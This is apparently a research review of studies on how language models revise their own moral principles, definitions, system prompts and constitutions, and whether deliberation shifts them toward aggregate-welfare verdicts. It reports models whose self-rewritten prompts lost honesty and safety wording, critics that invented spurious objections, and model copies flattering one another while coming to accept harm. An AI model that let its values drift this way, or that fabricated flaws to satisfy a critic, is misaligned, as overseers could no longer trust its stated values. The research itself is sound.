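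The prompt in this experiment told GPT-5.5 to write concisely but preserve every claim, method, result and number. A revision loop can evidently tighten a text without discarding its content if the instructions protect that content. A developer could add a similar clause to a moral self-critique prompt, telling the model to keep every consideration it started with unless it finds a specific reason to distrust one. Checking whether the model followed that clause would be harder than checking whether a number is still in an abstract, because a model can keep the word "promise" in its principles while giving promises no weight of their own.

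A text may also stop changing because the model has no more useful changes to make. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured the gain from each round of revision on questions with known answers, and reports that the gain from repeated self-revision ran out immediately. Letting a model see a different model's answer did not produce lasting gains either, although the two models made different errors on about 30 per cent of the questions. If later rounds of moral self-critique also add almost nothing new, a verdict that is unchanged after ten rounds has little more support than one that is unchanged after the first.

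### Growth under counterexamples

Philosophers sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. They chose 20 concepts, including friend, weed, lying and forgiving, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short opening definition of each. One copy of a model then produced a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. In the longest chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In other chains, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds.

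Some of the counterexamples were good. A model objected to defining a game as an activity done for fun, because a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun is still playing a game. All five human raters accepted this, as did Opus, which rated most of the material. Another objection was that children's make-believe is a game without fixed rules. Opus accepted this too, but four of the five humans replied that make-believe without rules is not a game.

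Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its rated accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 per cent to 9 per cent.

Even these figures are probably too generous. Opus accepted 60 per cent of a sample of 60 counterexamples from the Opus chains, while the human raters accepted only 32 per cent on average. When a human and Opus disagreed, the human was nearly always stricter. The humans agreed with one another only modestly, and Opus agreed with their majority verdict about as well as they agreed with one another. Opus could therefore tell better counterexamples from worse ones, but it accepted too many.

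The fall in valid counterexamples is partly a good sign, since a better definition has fewer flaws. But the prompt requires a counterexample in every round, so once the critic runs out of real flaws, it describes spurious ones, and the next model revises the definition to deal with them. Drucker and Mahowald had told the models not to trivialise the definition or merely list exceptions, but the definitions became more and more like lists. Some criteria also came and went. In the Opus chains, the requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than just know things, changed status about four times per chain. Showing the models the full history of earlier rounds made little difference. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality.

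These chains did the opposite of collapsing into one principle, but they are weak evidence that moral revision would do the same. Lying and consent matter to ethics, but defining lying does not settle whether it is wrong or how much good would justify it. The rules also favour longer definitions, because the model doing the repair has to accept the counterexample and change the definition. If the definition were the principle "maximise total welfare" and the counterexample were J2, the judgment that a surgeon must not kill a patient for organs, the model would have to add something like "without killing anyone". It could not keep the principle and reverse its verdict on the surgeon, which is the step that leads to drift.

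The spurious counterexamples are more worrying. A critic that has to find an inconsistency among moral verdicts in every round will probably keep reporting them after it has found all the real ones. A bad objection adds only a few unnecessary words in the counterexample game, but it could eliminate a considered judgment in a loop that removes inconsistencies by giving up verdicts. Asking a second model to screen the objections would help only somewhat if that model is as lenient as Opus was. A stronger critic might do better, since 36 per cent of the counterexamples in the Opus chains were valid, compared with 21 per cent in the mixed chains, although the mixed chains also ran much longer.

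### Models that rewrite their own system prompts

In Stroganov's study of self-written system prompts, the models largely decided for themselves what counted as an improvement. Each model began with an empty prompt. It drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it, or declared that no further change was worth making. In a third of the runs the model had no assigned goal, in a third it had to make itself happier, and in the rest it had to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose. Six models each did three runs under each condition, for a total of 54, and most runs could continue for up to 20 versions.

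| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Drafts not adopted | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | Short prompts and few revisions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | Short prompts, in one run cut to almost nothing |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | More and more items on a list of values |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | Long prompts, some of which kept growing |
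| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | One named persona after another |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | New wording at roughly the same length |

One of Sonnet's runs is the clearest case of simplification in these studies. Its prompt grew from 269 words to 371, then shrank to 188, 73, 50 and finally 8: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet tried the 8-word prompt in more than 15 scenarios and found that it worked as well as the 50-word version. It explained that values generate behaviour, so instructions about how to apply them are "overhead". Someone who systematizes their values might reason the same way, deleting particular rules because they seem to follow from something deeper.

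But the final prompt still contains three values, and Sonnet's goal in that run was to become happier, not more consistent. The prompt no longer explicitly mentions being helpful or admitting uncertainty. This may not have affected Sonnet's answers much, because a trained assistant is usually helpful without being told to be. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts were slightly closer to its own replies than to the other models'.

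In 22 of the 54 runs, a version of the prompt lost all the vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had contained. The Claude models tended to lose words as they shortened their prompts, whereas Gemini and GPT-4o kept adding some values and removing others. The count may overstate the loss, because a keyword search can miss values expressed in other words. Still, it qualifies the earlier finding that honesty, clarity and curiosity persisted. Stroganov counted a value as shared by all the models if it appeared at the end of at least five of each model's nine runs, so a shared value could be missing from as many as four of a model's runs.

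Changing the prompts often had no visible effect on the models' behavior. For a sample of revisions, Stroganov generated answers to the model's own test questions under the old and new prompts, then asked the same model which answer was better without saying which prompt had produced it. He counted a preference only if it held when he swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons, most of them from a run that Stroganov had let continue for 101 versions. In that run, about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each version of the prompt were new, and GPT-4o described the revisions in its notes as major advances in empathy and ethics. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer one's in 3. Opus preferred the newer prompt's answer in 7 of 10, but most of those wins came from comparing its first prompt with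 no prompt.

The comparisons can identify revisions that made no difference or made answers worse by the model's own standards. They are much less useful for detecting a change in moral outlook, because such a change would rarely affect answers to ordinary requests, and when it did, the model might prefer its new answers.

A declaration that no more changes are needed is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It means that the model looked for problems and found none, and Opus did at least test its drafts heavily and discard most of them. GPT-4o hardly ever stopped, but its answers barely changed. We can't judge whether a model's values have moved by whether it stopped. The exact rates are also uncertain, with only three runs per condition. Every run started from an empty prompt, so the model had no written initial judgments to abandon, and even a run that ended with a single value would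 not have met the definition of systematizing drift.

### Rules that evolve to raise a score

In other experiments, a model revises written principles to raise a score that the researchers have chosen. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six AI agents on a small grid, where two teams gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least. The researchers then used the same language model that played the agents to rewrite the agents' constitution, over 30 rounds of variation and selection. The constitutions that survived were mainly those with the highest score:

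score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

A score below zero counts as zero. Kumar and colleagues chose the three terms to represent different moral concerns. Productivity stands for aggregate welfare, survival for the protection of the worst off, and conflict for the harm agents do to one another. The best evolved constitution scored 0.556. One that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for the purpose scored 0.332, and one with instructions for agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249.

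The whole gain over the helpful, harmless and honest constitution came from productivity, which rose from 30 to 91 per cent. Survival could not improve, because the simulation always removed four of the six agents, and conflict was already at zero under the older constitution. This left productivity as the only one of the score's three moral terms that could improve. Communication also fell from 62 per cent of agents' actions to less than 1 per cent under the evolved constitution. The score does not reward honesty in itself, so the search favours a rule about honesty only if the rule happens to raise one of the three terms.

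This result is closer to Nguyen's value capture than to systematizing drift, since the pressure comes from an outside measure rather than a search for consistency. The rules also concern a game about wood and stone, and the agents had no considered judgments to lose. But the result is relevant to developers who think a scoring rule will protect every value it lists. If only one of those values can vary across the cases in a loop, the loop will optimise that one.

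Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, examined what happens to such rules when circumstances change. In one of their games, each player receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally. Evolution produced rules to contribute all ten tokens and pay to punish anyone who contributed less. When the game multiplied the pool by 1.5, agents following these rules scored 0.470, compared with 0.332 for agents with no rules. When the multiplier was 0.75, every contribution destroyed value, but the rules still required players to contribute everything. Agents following them scored 0.477, while agents without rules scored 0.513. Agents who could propose and vote on rules during play scored highest in that version, at 0.536, because they knew the multiplier and could adjust.

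A moral principle can fail for the same reason. If a loop tests "maximise total welfare" only on cases like J1, where saving five people rather than one seems plainly right, the principle will pass every test. The model would have no reason to qualify it until someone presented a case like the surgeon's, and by then training might already have built the principle into the model.

### What decides the direction

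How a model revises its values seems to depend heavily on the critic's standard. Suppose a model's stated values include the welfare principle and J2, the verdict that the surgeon must not kill the patient. If the critic rewards coverage of cases and treats verdicts as evidence, as in the counterexample game, the model keeps J2 and lengthens the principle to fit it. If the critic rewards brevity, the longer principle scores lower, and reversing J2 becomes the easier way to resolve the conflict.

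As with Edward and James, a critic that rewards only agreement between verdicts and principles scores both repairs equally, so the layout of the loop may determine which one the model makes. When the principle stands at the top of every prompt and the cases arrive one at a time, each round sets a fixed principle against a single verdict, and the verdict is easier to change. After five such rounds, the model could have reversed J2 to J6 without ever detecting that its principle conflicts with five of its six initial judgments. If all six cases had appeared together, it might have concluded that the principle was mistaken. Agreement is also the standard a model can meet fastest, so its answers may stop changing soon after either repair.

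Stroganov's results complicate this account, because models with identical instructions revised their prompts in opposite directions. When asked to make themselves happier, Sonnet cut one prompt to 8 words and GPT-5.1 expanded one to about 2,800, mostly by giving itself permission to feel glad, to stop, or to like how it works. The instructions did not say whether a shorter or more complete prompt was better, so each model applied its own standard. A request to "make your moral views more consistent" is similarly open, so one model may delete principles and another may add exceptions. A developer who has tested the loop on one model therefore cannot assume that its successor will behave the same way.

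The studies differ in their models, tasks and prompts, and nobody has yet kept the model and the set of moral judgments fixed while changing only what the critic rewards. The critic's standard is therefore a plausible but not yet established explanation of why some texts grew while others shrank or settled.

Most of these loops are also designed to end each round with one agreed text. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a way of revising an AI system's constitution without this requirement. It marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and records positions that the document did not adopt. A model using this scheme could mark J4, the judgment that one may save one's own child over two strangers, as contested instead of deleting it, and a later round could reconsider it. So far, its developers have tested the process only in simulations of committees with some bad actors,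 not by training a model. A developer who adopted the scheme would also have to change the coherence scores described earlier, because they would penalize a model for following the scheme and keeping both J4 and a principle that contradicts it.

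## Do language models shift toward aggregate welfare when they deliberate?

The loops in the previous section revised texts such as definitions and lists of rules. Other researchers have given language models moral dilemmas and found that discussion or longer reasoning often makes them more likely to endorse harming one person to help several. But a model can change such a verdict without adopting the principle that only total welfare matters. If it reverses J2, the judgment that a surgeon must not kill a patient for organs, it may still judge that promises bind and that competent patients may refuse treatment. To adopt the principle, it would have to give up those judgments too whenever following them would lower total welfare. None of these studies has yet shown a model doing that.

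### Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm

Psychologists often measure utilitarian attitudes with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which asks people how far they agree with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the willingness to promote everyone's good equally, even when this leaves one worse off. An example is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if one could donate it to a cause that does a great deal of good. The other four concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good. An example is that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage. Utilitarians should tend to agree with both groups of statements. Many other people agree with only one group, such as generous donors who would never sacrifice anybody.

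In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) gave the scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. Because a questionnaire's wording can affect models' answers, they wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They asked each question ten times per version, averaged the answers and compared the averages with those of 282 people from an earlier survey. The table gives some of the results.

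| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Most models rejected instrumental harm more firmly than people did. Small models also endorsed impartial beneficence very strongly, while larger ones came closer to the human average. The models did not match the typical answers of philosophers from any school, including utilitarians. Nine of the models gave similar answers to 90 new statements, which GPT-4 had drafted and three experts had checked. The results are too old to describe current models, but they suggest that if a model of this kind moves towards utilitarianism, its reluctance to harm people has to weaken most.

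### Discussions among copies of a model

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether discussion shifts models toward aggregate welfare. They used GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated a decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. The researchers prompted them to seek a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

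Models rated harmful acts that helped more people higher in groups than alone. The pooled estimate is 0.31 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.4 times as high in a group. For personal dilemmas, in which the agent harms someone directly, such as by pushing them to their death, the estimate is 0.594, or odds about 1.8 times as high. A model with a 30 per cent chance of rating such an act 5 or more when alone would have about a 44 per cent chance in a group. Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant change for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that leads to a death.

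Results for pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly overall. All six models shifted on personal dilemmas, Gemma 3 the most, but GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. The models' average solo ratings for these dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the scale's midpoint of 4, meaning neither acceptable nor unacceptable. A higher rating in a group may therefore still be on the unacceptable side of the scale.

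In one published discussion, two copies of a model considered whether it is acceptable for a parent to choose which of their two children an enemy doctor will kill in an experiment. If the parent refuses to choose, the doctor will kill both. The copies' ratings rose from 2 to 3, 4 and 5, stayed at 5 for a while and then rose to 6. In private, one copy went up to 7. At the start, a copy mentioned the utilitarian argument that choosing would save one child. After that, they talked mostly about coercion, parental love and what they called "moral resilience". Several times they raised a score because the old one might underestimate the complexity of the situation.

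Neither copy proposed that one should always maximise total welfare, and approving of the parent's choice doesn't require that principle. The child chosen to die would also die if the parent refused to choose, so choosing saves one child and leaves the other no worse off. Someone who thinks welfare can never be added up across people could approve of that. We can't tell from one dialogue why ratings rose across the whole experiment, but calculations of welfare contributed little to the rise in this one.

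### Consequences, norms and inaction

Even when a sacrifice increases total welfare, approving of it is ambiguous evidence of concern for aggregate welfare. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out that people with strong psychopathic traits approve of such sacrifices more often than others. This is probably because they care less about causing harm, not because they care more about everyone's welfare. In standard dilemmas, the option with the better outcome always breaks a moral norm, so a researcher can't distinguish more concern for outcomes from less concern for norms. That option also usually requires action, so a person who prefers to do nothing will seem firmly committed to moral rules.

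Gawronski and Ng describe a way to separate the influences of consequences, norms and inaction, called the CNI model. Each dilemma has four variants. In one example, a hospital director has a patient with a contagious virus. In two variants, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the patient a drug that will kill her, which a norm against killing forbids. In the other two, the patient will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home. A norm of care requires this, but it may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one variant and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

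The CNI model represents a response as a sequence of possibilities. With probability C, the person chooses whatever has the better consequences. If consequences don't settle the choice, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and otherwise acts. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the probability of acting is therefore:

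C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

A trolley study observes only this kind of case. Suppose C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6. The formula then gives 0.44. It gives 0.52 if we raise C to 0.4, but it also gives 0.52 if we leave C alone and lower N to 0.2. The other three variants tell the two changes apart:

| Probability of acting when | At the start | After C rises | After N falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids the act and it does more good than harm | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
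| A norm forbids the act and it does more harm than good | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| A norm requires the act and it does more good than harm | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| A norm requires the act and it does more harm than good | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The person with the lower N also kills the patient more often when the virus causes only cramps, which no utilitarian would recommend.

Human groups approve of sacrifices more often than individuals do. Marta Rokosz and colleagues used the CNI model to find out why. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, Rokosz's team found an increase only in sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that groups of language models instead become either less sensitive to norms or more impartial.

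Their data support only part of this conclusion. They used CNI dilemmas but compared average ratings for each variant, without reporting estimates of C, N and I. When they pooled the models, ratings rose significantly only where the act both did more good than harm and respected the norm. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in human groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models differ from people. Because consequences and norms both favour acting in that variant, the rise could also reflect greater respect for norms or a greater readiness to approve of action in general. Among individual models, GPT-4.1 in groups became more accepting of norm violations that produced the better outcome, whereas Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes.

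The evidence for greater impartiality is weaker still. Keshmirian and colleagues also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, and state that agreement with impartial beneficence rose in groups when the models were pooled. But their estimates for individual models show a significant fall for GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ and no significant change for the other three. They don't explain the discrepancy. Agreement with instrumental harm rose significantly for every model except Qwen3. If the individual estimates are right, most models came to agree more with harming some people for a greater good, but not with impartial concern for everyone's welfare. A model that had adopted total welfare as its principle should have agreed more with both.

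A model that judges by aggregate welfare should treat harmful omissions much like harmful acts when the outcomes are the same. In groups, on a set of dilemmas that separated acts from omissions, QwQ and Qwen3 became more accepting of harmful acts, while Qwen2.5 became less so. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harmful omissions that had benefits. These changes are hard to explain by a single principle.

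### Discussion compared with self-critique

Discussion among copies of a model resembles a self-critique loop. The copies have the same training and receive no new facts, so the model could have written any of their arguments alone. Each copy also rereads the earlier answers and revises its own in response. If a model's own arguments tend to change its verdict, that verdict can move a long way in either procedure without new evidence.

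However, the copies are prompted to reach consensus, whereas a model critiquing itself is prompted to find faults. The copies also discuss each dilemma afresh, so they never have to reconcile their verdict on the surgeon with their verdict on promises, or write down a principle that later cases must fit. The setup therefore lacks the pressure towards a single theory described in earlier sections. The researchers also did not train a model on the outcome, so a shift in one discussion could not carry over to the next.

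The copies may also have been agreeable to each other. In the discussion about the two children, nearly every turn after the first begins by praising the other copy's analysis. Keshmirian and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on the arguments, and it labelled 12 per cent of those written alone as approval, compared with 33 per cent of those from groups. Discussion might have made the copies more approving, although the approval could equally be a result of the higher ratings.

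The solo models answered only once, whereas the groups had six rounds. Keshmirian and colleagues did not include a model that revised its own answer six times, so we don't know whether the second speaker or the extra rounds caused the shift. If the extra rounds caused it, a self-critique loop would probably shift verdicts in the same direction. If the shift came from the search for agreement, a loop might avoid it, and so might a group with one copy assigned to dissent, which Keshmirian and colleagues suggest testing.

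Deliberation doesn't inherently favour consequences. The psychological study *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* used the CNI model on people and found the effect its title describes.

### Reasoning models and the trolley problem

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, which is a form of deliberation without a second speaker. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They asked each model 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, diverting a trolley from five people towards one, and 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The prompts named the dilemmas without describing them and asked for a yes or no.

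On the trolley problem, o1-mini answered yes 99 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 42 per cent. On the footbridge problem, o1-mini answered yes 40 per cent of the time and refused to answer 33 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o never answered yes. Pfeffer and colleagues called this a utilitarian turn. They wondered whether stronger logical ability makes it easier for models to apply moral arithmetic than to respect rights, which are harder to express as a procedure. They acknowledged that they had used only one wording per dilemma.

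Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, using four wordings: the original prompt, one that reversed the order of "yes" and "no", one that described the dilemma in full, and one that asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of "Should I?". The table shows the percentage of yes answers for two of the wordings. o3-mini and o3 are the reasoning models.

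| Model | Trolley, original | Trolley, described | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 |

For the trolley problem, the supposed utilitarian turn disappeared when Himmelreich changed the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o had said yes less often mainly because it refused or gave no clear answer 69 per cent of the time. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training that responds to requests for advice. When he instead described the dilemma or asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, GPT-4o approved almost every time. In his view, reasoning made the models' answers less sensitive to wording, but no more utilitarian.

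The footbridge results partly support Pfeffer and colleagues. With a full description, both reasoning models often approved of pushing the man, while the two non-reasoning models never did. With the original wording, refusals again obscured much of the difference because o3-mini declined to answer 86 per cent of the time. But when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was morally permissible, GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, answered yes 92 per cent of the time.

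GPT-4o-mini's answers are weak evidence for either side, because it also answered yes to the trolley problem when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no. Even GPT-4o's answers were unstable. Its share of yes answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30 to 14 per cent within nine days, with no change in model version. All four models are from OpenAI, and the newest dates from April 2025, so we can't infer from either study how current models would answer.

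Himmelreich thinks the results point to a utilitarian "default", which he finds more worrying than a utilitarian turn because a default may not respond to the features of a case. The trolley answers alone can't establish even a default, because Ross could also pull the lever if he judged that the duty to save five people outweighs the duty not to harm one. The footbridge case is a better test because the man's body is the means of saving the others, as the patient's is in J2. In the footbridge case, the same models often said no or refused to answer.

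### The reasons models give

If deliberation leads models to a single principle, their reasons should become more uniform as they reason more. Samway and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave in the car-crash dilemmas described earlier into 16 types, eight about outcomes and eight about duties or fairness. They also scored how strongly each model favoured the larger group, from 0 (always saving the single person) to 1 (always saving the group). Models that reasoned before choosing averaged 0.79, compared with 0.64 for models that chose first and explained afterwards.

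When the models reasoned before choosing, they favoured saving the larger group more often but appealed less to outcomes. One explanation is that concern for equality can also favour saving more people. If every life has the same value, five lives have a stronger claim than one, and models that cited equality more often did tend to save the larger group. A researcher who saw only the verdicts might have inferred a shift towards utilitarianism that the stated reasons do not support.

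Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models. All six favoured the larger group more than their counterparts did, and five appealed more to outcomes. This fits Pfeffer and colleagues' hypothesis better than the trolley results do, but the comparison covers only six pairs and the statistical evidence is only moderately strong. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* describes a less specific shift. It reports that reasoning models prefer choices based on either consequences or rules and sometimes override autonomy and privacy, while other models stay closer to human intuitions.

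In Samway and colleagues' data, the types of reasons that more capable models gave varied with whether the two groups were the same size. These models appealed more to outcomes than weaker models did when the sizes differed, and more to duties and fairness when the sizes were equal. A model with only one basic principle might give these reasons, but so might a pluralist who thinks that numbers matter when they differ and that fairness should decide when they don't.

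*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies how much models are told about consequences. In one scenario, the choice is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, people's preferences moved moderately, while some of the larger commercial models reversed theirs completely, which the paper calls "hyper-utilitarian". But models in the GPT-4 and Claude families also reversed completely when the text included emotional detail about sleepless nights and anxiety. These models may simply overreact to whatever a prompt emphasises.

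Such reversals are also far from typical. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models gave the same verdict on a dilemma with and without a description of the consequences 73 to 97 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the more recent models in these studies, agreement was 84 per cent on 100 dilemmas, so describing the consequences changed a minority of its verdicts. We would expect this of a model that gives consequences some weight, but we can't tell from this figure how much, because the dilemmas themselves may already have suggested the likely outcomes.

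A principle stated in a prompt may also fail to determine a model's verdicts. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim found that GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian" on trolley-like dilemmas and essentially ignored an instruction to decide deontologically, by duties and rules instead of outcomes. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that many models answered a moral survey as if guided by nearly stable principles, but warns that a model may violate the same norms in a more adversarial or ambiguous setting. Consistent verdicts also don't show that a model follows a single principle, because an agent can be stable and still have several basic values, as with the scoring rule for welfare and consent described earlier.

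### Training a model on one principle

Developers have also given a model a single broad principle from the start. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) replaced Anthropic's usual list of principles with one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They then trained a 175-billion-parameter assistant using human judgments of helpfulness and the second stage of Constitutional AI described earlier.

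Crowdworkers rated the assistant trained on the general principle almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on the usual list of principles. It also expressed less desire for power or survival, although the principle mentioned neither. Only the largest models could generalise from a single principle. Kundu and colleagues also compared how well general and specific principles discouraged five traits, including a stated desire for power and a tendency to seek risks. The specific principles did slightly better, and the researchers concluded that detailed lists give developers finer control over particular harms.

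This is the closest any of these studies comes to a model with one principle, but people chose the principle, and "best for humanity" does not mean total welfare. Someone could believe that humanity is best off when people keep their promises and respect one another's refusals. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the model fills in the meaning from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before the model is used. The principle also had several wordings, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) adapts nine of them, ranging from promoting human welfare to avoiding any harm to humanity. These can conflict, since a policy that harms a few people may raise total welfare.

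We also can't tell from the results how the assistant would handle J2 to J6. Crowdworkers compared its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and other tests checked for worrying statements about power or survival. A strict utilitarian and a follower of Ross could both do well on these, because both would normally refuse to help with a crime. A developer who relied on such tests could therefore miss that a model had lost several duties.

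Later work has mostly kept more than one principle. The robotics researchers used the single rule only as a baseline. *C3AI* (2025) describes a selection procedure that cut 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training, and the shorter list still includes harm reduction, equal rights and basic freedoms. Anthropic instead wrote a long constitution in 2026, as described earlier. Kundu and colleagues had already warned that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

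## When giving up judgments for a simpler theory is justified

A model that gives up J3, the judgment that one should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, may have corrected a mistake. People make errors in their moral judgments. If one principle fits most of those judgments, that is some evidence that the principle is true, and we can use it to check the rest. A judgment that contradicts the principle is probably an error, so whoever holds it should revise it.

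Wei Dai suspected that people reason roughly this way when they adopt a moral theory, and he gave an example in which the reasoning works. People's impressions of which of two shapes is bigger usually match the shapes' areas. But a 2 by 9 centimetre rectangle may look bigger than a 4 by 5 centimetre one. Someone who learns that the areas are 18 and 20 square centimetres will give up that impression, because the concept of area explains so many of their other impressions.

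Fitting a line to noisy measurements is similar. Suppose you hang six different weights from a spring and measure how far it stretches each time. A complicated enough curve will pass through all six points, while a straight line will miss most of them slightly. But the line will usually predict a seventh measurement better, because the curve also fits your measurement errors.

Giving up judgments for a simpler theory is justified in these examples because they meet two conditions. First, there is a fact to get right, which you can check by cutting the rectangles into small squares and counting them, or by hanging a seventh weight. Second, the errors are scattered. If you had held the ruler a centimetre too low every time, all six measurements would be wrong in the same direction, and so would the line. It is doubtful that moral judgments meet either condition.

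Dai told a reader that he wasn't sure the method fails in ethics, but he found it suspicious that people who use it arrive at theories as different as utilitarianism and egoism, whereas people who measure the same rectangles agree. Agents in the formal model do not all reach the same outcome either, but Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that the process brings their views closer together. Dai advised doing nothing irreversible until we understand such disagreements better, and he thought adopting a moral theory could be irreversible if it permanently changed one's intuitions. Training a model on its own revised answers carries the same risk, although a model, unlike a person, can be copied beforehand.

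### Simplicity as evidence

Many philosophers take it for granted that a moral theory should be simple. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, asks what could justify preferring a simple theory that contradicts many of our judgments. He thinks the most natural answer is that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and he adapts an argument for this from the philosophy of science. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably wrote them together, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if each had written the same essay alone.

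In ethics, the facts to explain include that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness are each wrong. A pluralist explains these facts by separate duties, while a monist explains them by one feature that the acts share, perhaps that they cause suffering. Suppose there are n possible duties, and we know only that morality contains several unrelated ones. Then 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of duties might hold, and only one matches the facts. If a single feature decides everything and there are m candidates for it, there are only m possibilities. The facts are therefore less of a coincidence if monism is true.

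Six possible duties, one for each of J1 to J6, give 64 combinations. Suppose there are also ten candidate features, that monism and pluralism start out equally probable, and that the possibilities within each view are equally likely. A one-feature theory that fits all six judgments is then 6.4 times as probable as the list of six duties.

But simple moral theories rarely fit all our judgments. Zhao says our choice should depend on how much simplicity raises a theory's probability, whether we already expected the truth to be simple, and how much we trust our judgments. He gives no figures, but we can extend the example. Let e be the chance that any one judgment is wrong, and suppose the errors are independent. A one-feature theory that conflicts with k judgments is more probable than the list of six duties only if ((1 − e)/e)<sup>k</sup> is less than 6.4.

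| Misfits among six judgments | Chance of error needed for the simpler theory to win |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 14% |
| 2 | More than 28% |
| 3 | More than 35% |
| 4 | More than 39% |
| 5 | More than 41% |

Giving up one judgment in six for a simple theory is reasonable if our judgments are moderately unreliable. But "maximise total welfare" contradicts five of the six, so accepting it is reasonable only if our judgments are little better than chance. The exact numbers don't matter much. With two candidate features instead of ten, the error rate needed to justify that theory would still be 33 per cent.

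A monist could correctly object that J1 to J6 were chosen to embarrass utilitarians, and that total welfare fits most everyday judgments. But a list of duties fits those judgments too, so they don't favour either theory. They would help the monist only if the pluralist had to add new duties to explain them, in which case each new duty would double the simpler theory's advantage.

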